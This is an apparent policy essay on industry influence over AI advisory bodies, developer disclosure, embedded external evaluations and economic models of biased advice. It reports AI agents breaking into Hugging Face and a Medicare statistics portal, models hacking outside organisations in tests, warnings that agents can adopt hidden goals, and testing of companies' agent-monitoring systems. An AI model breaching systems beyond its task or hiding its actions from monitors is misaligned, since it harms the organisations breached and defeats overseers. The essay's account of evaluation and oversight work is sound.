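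None of them works for a frontier developer, but they have less direct interests. Radical Ventures and Pichette's former firm have both invested in Cohere, and the council is to advise on national champions. Bengio's tie is to the government he is advising, which financially backs LawZero.

Carney's office justified the mix by arguing that AI now affects so many sectors that the government needs a wider range of expertise. The membership partly supports this argument, since a former national security adviser knows things about threats that a computer scientist doesn't, and a pension manager can judge whether a plan for data centres would attract investment.

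AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* accepted the argument and used it to criticise the council's membership. It sorted the members by sector and found nobody clearly from civil society, and no seats reserved for labour, Indigenous peoples, disabled people or young people. The task force had drawn much criticism, but it had included a union researcher and the head of a First Nations organisation.

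The government also has separate councils for labour, culture and technical advice. The labour council first met three days after Prime Minister Carney announced his own council. BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says* reported that the labour council is to be a standing channel between labour and the AI ministry. That is better than no channel, but it will not help workers much if the labour council sees AI adoption plans only after the prime minister's council has settled them.

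### Europe's expert group and its red lines

The European Commission had faced a similar dispute several years earlier. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members came from universities, civil society and companies such as Google, IBM and SAP. The Commission asked them to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy.

One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Candidates included autonomous weapons and government systems that score citizens. The guidelines, published in April 2019, listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives, among others, had insisted on dropping the phrase "red lines". He called the guidelines "ethics washing" and counted only four ethicists in the group.

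The change of wording mattered because officials can enforce "never do this" but can leave a "concern" unaddressed for years. But the account of why the wording changed comes from a member who lost the argument. Other members may have thought that a ban didn't belong in voluntary guidelines, since the group had no power to forbid anything.

Later events partly support that reading. In June 2019 the same group, which still included the same companies, recommended a ban on using AI for mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring. Industry members may have weakened one document, but they did not keep this prohibition out of the law. The Act does not address the other red line because it excludes military uses, though defence is largely a matter for national governments.

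### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them a way to show that they are complying. The Commission kept company staff from drafting the code. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three successive drafts.

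Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs had good reason to hold these meetings, since they needed to know what a safety test involves and how long it takes. But if a developer says a test is impractical and no outside researcher is present, nobody may be able to challenge the claim.

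The text changed between drafts, partly in ways that developers would welcome. The first two drafts required makers of the most powerful models to assess the danger of large-scale discrimination. The third, in March 2025, moved it to an optional list. The final code requires these developers always to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but they have more freedom to decide what counts.

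The code also calls for outside evaluators to test the most powerful models. A developer can skip this if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is practical, because few organisations can do this work, but it also gives developers less reason to help new evaluators get started.

The workshops may not have caused these changes. The AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the special capabilities of the most advanced models, and even simple software can discriminate, so the chairs could have moved discrimination for legal reasons. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested against making risks to rights optional, and Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out. Authors and publishers wanted stronger copyright protection.

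Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

Because signing was voluntary, developers had influence that did not depend on holding seats. The chairs could write what they liked, but a code that every large developer refused to sign would have been of little use to the Commission. Any independent drafter of voluntary rules has this problem. The threat of refusal is weaker in Europe than it would be in the United States, because a company that refuses the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

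### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They assess policy-relevant evidence but do not prescribe policy. Governments still need to find the results useful, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* calls the balance between political relevance and scientific freedom fragile.

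In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first brief on a single subject, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with this break-in. The panel said that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. It warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. It pointed to practices that aviation and medicine already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but thought these might not be enough.

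The brief does well on two of the tests of good advice. It was timely, appearing within about two months of the break-in. It was also candid, because it separated what the incident had shown from what might happen later and did not predict a severe loss of control.

The panel's earlier work, a preliminary report in July, got a worse review. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. Elsewhere in the report, the members traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Salvaggio blamed the omission on an attempt to sound neutral. Forty experts who must agree on a definition have every reason to leave out the contentious part, so a panel's wording can suit companies even if no company asked for it.

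In September 2026, four days after the panel released its brief, Byline Times challenged the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Barring company employees from the panel would not have prevented this, because researchers who don't work for an AI developer can still depend on donors who helped fund one.

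The panel was hard on OpenAI in its brief, which suggests that the ties did not make it lenient. But donors can influence which subjects researchers study as well as what they conclude. Someone who funds research on loss of control, for example, would be glad to see the panel start with that subject rather than job losses. The break-in was an obvious place to start anyway. To find out whether grants influenced the choice, one would need to know who funds each member and how the panel chose its first subject.

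## What do developers know that governments do not, and does a seat make them share it?

The usual reason for giving developers a seat is that they know things officials don't. This argument is weaker for the things outsiders can find out without a developer's help.

| What developers know | What an outsider can learn without them |
|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | Almost nothing until release, unless someone leaks it |
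| Results of internal tests | Only what the developer publishes, though outsiders can run their own tests on released models |
| Incidents | Something, if the victim notices |
| How well safeguards work | A lot for public products, very little for the systems that monitor internal use |
| Costs | Rough totals, but not the cost of a particular test or rule |
| Research speed | A rough estimate from benchmark scores, but not the cause |

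The hardest case is unreleased models, which a developer may use internally long before selling them. Some severe risks can arise in that time. The testing organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development.

Outsiders need a developer's permission to attack the systems that monitor its own agents, although anyone can attack a public chatbot's safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, got that permission from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. According to METR's *Updates*, its testers spent three weeks on each company's monitoring and found new vulnerabilities in both.

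Benchmark scores show roughly how fast models improve but not why. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes Anthropic's explanation that human researchers were responsible. Anthropic added that its most direct evidence for this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

### The case for having developers in the room

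Developers can tell officials which rules won't work. In August 2026 the White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft framework for voluntary testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Trump reportedly wanted companies to submit models 30 days before release. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how long a serious test takes and how much a model still changes in the month before release. An engineer who has tested and released models could tell officials this much sooner than they could learn it by trial and error.

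Developers may also be the first to see that a model has a dangerous new ability. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. According to SiliconANGLE, Mythos prompted the government's first fears about such systems, and in June Trump ordered his cybersecurity team to develop tests for them. If Anthropic had said nothing, officials might have learned of the ability from an attack.

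These benefits are real, but they did not depend on seats. The White House called the companies to a meeting about a draft, and Anthropic has no seat on the President's council. Apollo, which is not a developer, explained what a test just before release would miss.

### What developers disclosed, and where

Developers with seats on advisory bodies have disclosed little, as far as the public can tell. Members of the Homeland Security board admitted that firms were reluctant to share information, but press accounts of their meeting and summaries of their framework mention no unreleased capability, incident or failed test. This is weak evidence of what a seat can do, because nobody had asked the board for such facts and members may have said more in private. The President's council will be a better test, since its report must cover how well companies control their models.

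Developers disclosed incidents in other ways. Anthropic admitted in a blog post that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI emailed Australia after a delay to report a break-in.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent took some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the break-in nine days after the email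 arrived.

Sam Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, that same month. Marles said that Altman did not mention the break-in, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it, or may have thought his security team was dealing with it. Australia learned more about the break-in from an email to a public inbox than from this meeting.

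OpenAI told the government about the break-in 84 days after it happened. It seems not to have noticed the break-in for up to 55 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew and was still investigating. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A seat on an Australian council might have shortened the delay once OpenAI knew about the break-in, but OpenAI could not have shared what it had not yet noticed.

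### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have learned far more than any council is known to have. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

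METR's access also showed how much a public document can leave out. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, Anthropic's best guess was just short of double, but it also called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, as Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for research speed. After reading both versions, METR agreed that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An official who had read only the public version could have quoted it accurately and still underestimated that possibility.

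METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to hand over the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

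Anthropic's reason is serious, because anybody worried about the pace of AI should not want every developer to learn how to go faster. But it is a much stronger reason against publishing the evidence than against showing it in confidence to a few officials. Parliament currently does not know how strong the evidence is, although a non-profit does.

OpenAI began its own scheme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

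This is less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That matters because employees, Von Arx said, "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

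All this access is voluntary. In an earlier pilot with several developers, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have withdrawn for any reason. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a motive to soften its criticism, even if it isn't paid. METR doesn't seem to have done so. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR access again that August.

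### Reporting laws and subpoenas

The law can also make developers disclose information. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. SB 53 also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law also covers unreleased models. And it protects whistleblowers, which gives officials a source other than executives.

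If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare break-in, counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 27 August under California's rule and by 15 August under New York's. But the break-in probably would not have counted as a critical incident under SB 53, which covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case. The definition of an incident may therefore matter more than the deadline, and a deadline that runs from the date of discovery does little about a company that is slow to look for incidents. The reports also go to American state officials, so they would be of little use to the Australian government.

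A subpoena can obtain more, because the investigator chooses what to ask for. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company can't ignore a subpoena as it could a question from a fellow council member. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so officials may learn little from its inquiry about what next year's models will be able to do. Investigators also need some idea of what information exists before they can ask for it.

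### Why an executive might keep quiet

Even an executive who wants to help has reasons to withhold information from a council, most obviously that competitors also sit on it. Anthropic would be unlikely to share the evidence it removed from METR's report with a council that includes Zuckerberg and Brin. Papers given to a federal committee can also become public, although the law exempts trade secrets.

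The company's lawyers will also worry that a frank account of an incident could be used in a lawsuit. For a listed company such as Meta or Nvidia, news of a failed safety test might affect the share price, and the President's council includes technology investors. A private briefing would keep the news from competitors and investors, but it would not remove the legal risk.

Developers sometimes also have reasons to share what they know. White's letter broadly agreed with METR's findings and mentioned a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Alarming facts about research speed help make the case for that law. A developer that opposed it would have less reason to volunteer such facts, so what officials hear may depend on which policy each company wants.

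### Can the government judge what it hears?

If an executive does share an internal result, somebody in government still has to work out whether it means what the executive thinks it means, which can be difficult even for specialists. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

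METR's May review gives a more ordinary example. Anthropic's risk report cited a survey the company had done of its staff about their use of a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also knew from its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An official without that background could easily have taken the results at face value.

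In the United States this work would fall to the federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, roughly seven times the centre's annual funding, though that money may have to last several years.

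Developers don't necessarily want the centre to stay weak. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may prefer a capable federal tester to a different set of rules in every state, but the request would be sensible even without that motive.

Critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House worry that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press, while other observers think being closer to the president could bring it more funding.

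With more money and power, the AI centre could do what federal car safety researchers do. They crash cars into walls, analyse the results and publish them. If a car maker on an advisory committee calls a proposed standard impossible, officials can check the claim against their own data. The AI centre has depended on developers to share details of their models voluntarily, and because its reports are no longer public, few people outside government can use them to check a developer's claims.

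## When can a government rely on advice from an interested party?

Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly with small mathematical models. In each model, someone who knows a fact advises someone who must act on it, and the two want different things. Nobody has measured how biased any AI developer is, and the numbers in the examples below are invented. In other fields, researchers have measured how committee members with conflicts of interest vote, but a model makes it easier to see why advice goes wrong and what might fix it.

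### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of advice from an interested party in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser who knows the truth sends a message to a decision-maker, who then takes an action that affects them both. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it, so economists call this "cheap talk".

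Suppose a developer has built a new AI system whose risk, r, lies between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic). The developer knows r, but the government knows only that every value is equally likely. The government has to choose how strict its rules will be, on the same scale, and it wants strictness to equal r. The developer wants strictness to equal r − b, where b is its bias, and both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it gets and the strictness it wanted, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

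A developer with b = 0.1 is fairly public-spirited. If the risk is 0.6, it wants rules of strictness 0.5. If officials believed whatever number it gave them, it would report 0.5. Officials would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would report 0.4 instead. Officials would then add 0.2, and so on. Because this adjustment never settles, the developer can't credibly report an exact number.

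A vaguer message can. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with a cut-off, c, between them. When officials hear "low", they know that the risk lies between 0 and c, and their best choice is the midpoint, c/2. When they hear "high", their best choice is (1 + c)/2. The developer will use the words honestly only if, at a risk of exactly c, it doesn't care which one it says. Its preferred strictness at that point, c − b, must therefore lie halfway between the government's two responses:

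c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

Solving this gives c = ½ + 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7, and the government sets strictness at 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". Neither side can now do better by changing its behaviour. A developer that sees a risk of 0.8 wants strictness of 0.7. Saying "low" would get it only 0.35, which is further from what it wants than 0.85, so it admits that the risk is high. It would gain from understating the risk slightly, but it can only say "low" or "high".

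If a value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, its average squared distance from the midpoint is the square of the range's length divided by 12. Without advice, the range has length 1, so the government's expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With advice, the range has length 0.7 with probability 0.7 and length 0.3 with probability 0.3, so the expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.49/12 + 0.3 × 0.09/12, or about 0.031. The advice therefore removes nearly two thirds of the error, even though its source is biased and uses only two vague words.

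In this model, only vague advice is believable, though officials often take vagueness as a sign of evasion. A minister who insists on a figure will get one, but will learn no more from it than from "low" or "high".

A warning from this developer also narrows down the risk much more than a reassurance does, because "high" covers only 30% of the possible risks while "low" covers 70%. The government can rely on this difference only if it knows whether the developer tends to understate or overstate risks. A company might overstate a risk if it hopes an alarming announcement will impress customers or lead to rules that hurt its rivals. Its warnings would then deserve as much skepticism as its reassurances.

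As the bias grows, the cut-off moves up. When b reaches 0.25, the cut-off is ½ + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so the developer would never say "high", and "low" would tell officials nothing. At that point no informative message survives. With a smaller bias the developer can use more words, because each range needs to be only 4b shorter than the one below it. Crawford and Sobel proved in a more general setting that the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of their proof and corrected it, and the theorem stands.)

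| Developer's bias, b | Most messages that can survive | Cut-offs | Government's error with advice | Government's error if the developer set the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.083 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 1 | None | 0.083 | 0.09 |

The last column shows that, with a bias of 0.1, the government would do better to let the developer write the rules than to ask its advice. The developer would use everything it knows and end up 0.1 too lenient every time, which does less harm than the information lost when it only gives advice. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a self-regulatory organisation.

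This argument is fragile, though, because the government must know that the bias is small and that it stays small when the risk is high, which is when strict rules would cost the developer most. Also, in the model, a rule that is 0.1 too lax is just as bad as one that is 0.1 too strict. If the first leads to a disaster and the second to some extra paperwork, a consistent bias towards leniency is much worse than the table shows.

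The model has another stable outcome at every level of bias, in which officials ignore whatever the developer says and the developer, knowing this, has no reason to be accurate. Officials who dismiss all industry advice can therefore make it uninformative, even where the developer's bias is small enough for useful advice.

The developer also loses here. With b = 0.1, its expected loss is about 0.041. If it could bind itself to tell the truth, its loss would fall to 0.01, because the government would always set strictness at r, which is only 0.1 from what the developer wants. So even a biased developer has a reason to look for ways to prove what it says.

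### Evidence that officials can check

A developer can prove some of what it knows, for example with the log of a safety test. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two groups. In the first, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, advisers can say anything. In the second, which began with separate papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, advisers can withhold information but can't lie.

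*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) uses the example of a salesman. If he doesn't mention some feature of a product, buyers assume the feature is bad. The same reasoning applies to a developer with a test log. The risk still lies between 0 and 1, but the developer now wants the rules to be as lax as possible. It can show officials its result or say nothing.

If officials assume that a silent developer has an average risk, 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 will show it to get laxer rules. The silent ones will then all have results above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. Once officials realise this, developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 will want to show theirs too. The average among the silent rises again, and the process continues until only a developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it. Officials can then infer the worst result from silence,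 so the government learns every result without a subpoena.

In practice, companies often withhold bad news. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold earnings forecasts. Releasing such a forecast would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings, so fear of helping competitors doesn't explain the reluctance. One explanation Dye gives is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has a forecast at all, so they can't conclude from the silence that the news is bad.

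Suppose officials think there is an even chance that the developer has run a conclusive test. If it hasn't, it has no result to disclose. If it has, it will disclose the result only if doing so leads to laxer rules than staying silent would.

Silence can come from two kinds of developer. One has no result (probability ½), and its average risk is ½. The other has a result above s and is hiding it (probability ½ × (1 − s)), and its average risk is (1 + s)/2. The government's best response to silence is the weighted average of the two:

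s = [½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − s) × (1 + s)/2] ÷ [½ + ½ × (1 − s)]

This simplifies to s² − 4s + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The developer therefore hides any risk above this value, and officials who hear nothing set strictness equal to it.

The government's expected error is about 0.057, modestly higher than the 0.042 it would be if the developer showed every result it had. But the developer conceals results only about the most dangerous systems. When the risk is 0.95 and the developer has proof of it, the government still sets strictness at 0.59. The government also sets strictness at 0.59 for a developer that has run no test and so has nothing to hide. That developer's average risk is 0.5, but officials suspect it of hiding something.

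The risk level above which a developer hides a result depends on how sure officials are that the result exists. If they think the chance is 90% rather than 50%, the developer hides only risks above about 0.76. At 99%, it hides only those above about 0.91. Officials can therefore learn more from a developer, without seeing any extra results, by finding out which tests it has run. Someone who could tell them that every developer runs a particular test before release would help them.

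A good excuse for silence has the same effect as doubt about whether evidence exists. Anthropic redacted METR's report for fear of helping other developers, and that fear may be genuine. But suppose officials know that a result exists, and think there is an even chance that some such reason prevents the developer from showing it, whatever the result is. The algebra is the same as before, so a developer with no such reason can again hide any risk above 0.59. Showing the evidence in confidence to someone officials trust would remove the excuse.

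A lot of real advice falls between the two groups of models because the adviser can lie but lying may have consequences, which is the case Kartik studied. A chief executive who tells a council that a safeguard is "strong" risks very little. If the company signs a statement that its safeguard blocked 98 of 100 attacks, and an outside tester later finds that it blocked 60, the company may face a lawsuit or at least embarrassment. Officials can often get a developer to replace the first kind of claim with the second by asking what number would prove the claim wrong.

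### More developers, or an opponent

Governments often respond to worries about one company's bias by inviting several companies. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, asked whether a second adviser helps when nobody can check the advisers' claims. In their model, two experts with known biases both know the truth and speak one after the other.

"A Model of Expertise" (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) finds that consulting two experts is never beneficial if they lean the same way. Suppose two developers both want rules somewhat less strict than the true risk warrants. If the first slightly understates the risk, the second could correct it, but it has reason to agree because the correction would lead to rules it likes less. Officials then hear the same claim twice and learn no more than they would have from the less biased developer alone.

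Officials always benefit from consulting both experts if the two lean in opposite directions. An expert who wants rules slightly stricter than the risk warrants will object when a developer understates that risk, and the developer will object if the expert overstates it. Officials still cannot learn the whole truth if each expert speaks only once, but Krishna and Morgan showed that they may learn it in a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other.

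Most frontier developers, their investors and their suppliers probably lean the same way on questions such as whether to make safety tests compulsory. If every member of the President's council from those groups told officials that compulsory tests were unworkable, officials should count their agreement as roughly one piece of advice.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts have the same information. Real developers don't, since Google knows about Google's incidents and Meta knows about Meta's. A second developer can therefore add a great deal when officials ask each company about its own systems, even if both companies have the same bias. It adds much less when officials ask every company for a view on the same rule.

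The companies also don't have the same bias on every question, which can make their advice much more useful. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that if a policy has several dimensions and there is more than one adviser, the decision-maker can usually learn the whole truth, however large the conflicts of interest are. In Battaglini's 1999 working paper, this result holds if losses are squared distances, the advisers report at the same time, and their biases don't all point along the same line.

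Suppose the government must decide how strictly to test new models and how strictly to limit open ones. The right answers are 0.6 for testing and 0.4 for open models. One developer sells closed models and wants testing to be 0.1 laxer than it should be. It also wants limits on open models to be 0.1 stricter, because they hurt its rivals. The other gives away open models and wants both to be 0.1 laxer.

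Officials can't trust either developer's advice on either rule alone. But the closed developer's two biases cancel out in the total, so officials can ask it how strict the two rules should be when added together, and it answers 1.0. The open developer's biases cancel out in the difference, so they can ask it how much stricter testing should be than the limits on open models, and it answers 0.2. The right levels are therefore 0.6 for testing and 0.4 for the limits on open models. Neither company can gain by lying, because each controls only the part of the answer on which it agrees with the government.

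If both developers wanted both rules to be 0.1 laxer, officials could still trust them on the difference between the two rules, but could trust neither on the total. A council of like-minded developers might therefore give good advice on which of two dangers needs more attention and bad advice on how strict the rules should be overall. Their ranking of the dangers is reliable only if rules against each would cost them about the same.

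The trick works only if the government knows the direction of each company's bias quite precisely and each adviser knows the exact truth. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, studied several advisers reporting on one scale, and required their behaviour to hold up when each might have observed the truth slightly wrongly. Officials can then no longer learn everything, and the advisers report only ranges, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. But consulting advisers with small and opposite biases still helps. That is the safer lesson to take from these models, because it doesn't depend on perfect knowledge.

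### Who goes looking for the evidence?

In all of these cheap-talk models, the advisers already know the answer. But many questions about AI have no known answer, and finding one takes expensive work. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained in *Advocates* why paying two partisans to do this work can be better than paying one neutral investigator.

Suppose an agency already requires a safety test and can make it stricter, drop it, or leave it alone. There may be evidence that the test misses dangerous models, evidence that it blocks harmless ones, or both. If the agency gets only the first kind, it makes the test stricter, and if it gets only the second, it drops the test. If it gets both kinds or neither, it leaves the test alone. The agency can't see how hard anyone has looked for evidence, so it can base rewards only on the final decision.

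A single investigator is hard to motivate under these conditions. If the agency pays when the test changes, the investigator will stop after finding evidence on one side, since evidence on the other side would cancel it out. If the agency pays when the test stays the same, the investigator can earn the money by doing nothing. But the agency can hire two advocates and pay one if the test is tightened and the other if it is dropped. Each advocate then has a reason to search hard for one kind of evidence, and the agency hears both cases.

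Developers don't need to be hired as advocates, because a company that would save money if the agency dropped the test already has a reason to argue against it. Usually nobody earns anything comparable by showing that the test is too weak, so the agency gets one advocate where the model has two. The model therefore supports paying someone to argue for a stronger test, but not giving developers more seats.

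In *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) model interest groups that must search for evidence and can then show it or hide it. In their model, two opponents who investigate the same subject may each search less than they would alone.

The reason is again how officials interpret silence. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to work or fail, and a developer has a 50% chance of finding out which. It will report only good news. If nobody else is looking and the developer says nothing, officials should raise their estimate that the safeguard fails from 50% to 67%. The developer wants to avoid this, so it has a strong reason to look for proof that the safeguard works. Now add a safety group that also has a 50% chance of finding out and will report only bad news. If both stay silent, the estimate returns to 50%, because the safety group's silence is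 some evidence that the safeguard works. Silence now hurts the developer less, so it searches less hard for proof.

Groups on the same side are each tempted to leave the work to the others. For example, five developers on a council might all want a good study of what a testing rule would cost, but each might wait for another to pay for it.

Lefebvre and Martimort's result and the case for including opponents apply to different kinds of information, so they need not conflict. A developer learns a lot about its model simply by building it, whether or not an opponent is present. Lefebvre and Martimort's worry matters more for research that someone has to commission, such as studies of a rule's cost or a product's effect on children. Officials could assign each group its own subject to study, so that a group's silence on its subject would be suspicious. The developer would still choose which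 findings to show, so officials would need someone to check its work afterwards.

### Deals, shared mistakes and weak opponents

Advisers with opposing interests are useful only if they don't coordinate their advice. In the example with two rules, the closed and open developers disagreed about open models, but both wanted laxer testing. Suppose they meet before they report and agree that the closed developer will say the total should be 0.9 and the open developer will say the difference should be 0.1. The government then sets testing at 0.5 and limits on open models at 0.4. Both companies get closer to what they wanted than if they had reported truthfully, and only the public loses. Members of a council meet regularly and often write a joint text, which gives them many chances to make such a deal. Officials who want rivals to check each other should question them separately before they meet.

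A company can also influence people who look like its opponents. Bertrand and colleagues, quoted in Bownds's *How the insiders win* (2021), studied comments on proposed American regulations. They found that a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company gave it money. Non-profits that a company's foundation had recently funded also wrote comments closer in content to the company's own than other non-profits did. When the recipients commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

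This evidence comes from real rules rather than a model, but it doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may give to groups that already agree with it, perhaps just when a rule they both care about is coming up. Either way, an official who takes the non-profit for an independent voice is in danger of counting one opinion twice. Activists need salaries, so officials should ask who pays them. Some theories, such as the one in *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013), leave out this problem by assuming that money doesn't sway activists.

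Opposed advisers can't correct a mistake that they share. If a developer and one of its critics both rely on a benchmark that misses some dangerous ability, they may argue about how to respond to the score without noticing that it is wrong. Their agreement on the facts would then make officials too confident. Developers may also remain ignorant on purpose. Dye's model treats the chance that evidence exists as fixed, but a developer that expects bad news could decide not to run the test, and officials might then find nothing even if they demanded every document.

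Reputation may keep an adviser honest when officials can check its claims later. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a biased advocate advises a planner on a series of important decisions. Each time, the planner learns something about how accurate the advice was, so the advocate has less reason to distort it. The same incentive could work well for routine AI questions. If a developer tells the government that a test takes 30 days and a rival completes it in six days, officials will trust the developer's next estimate less.

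Reputation is weakest as a safeguard when the advice concerns rare disasters, the kind of severe risk that the President's council has to assess. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and none occurs, officials learn almost nothing about whether the estimate was right, because a catastrophe would also have been unlikely at one in fifty. A developer might also be honest for years on small matters and then use the trust it has earned to mislead officials on the decision that matters most to it.

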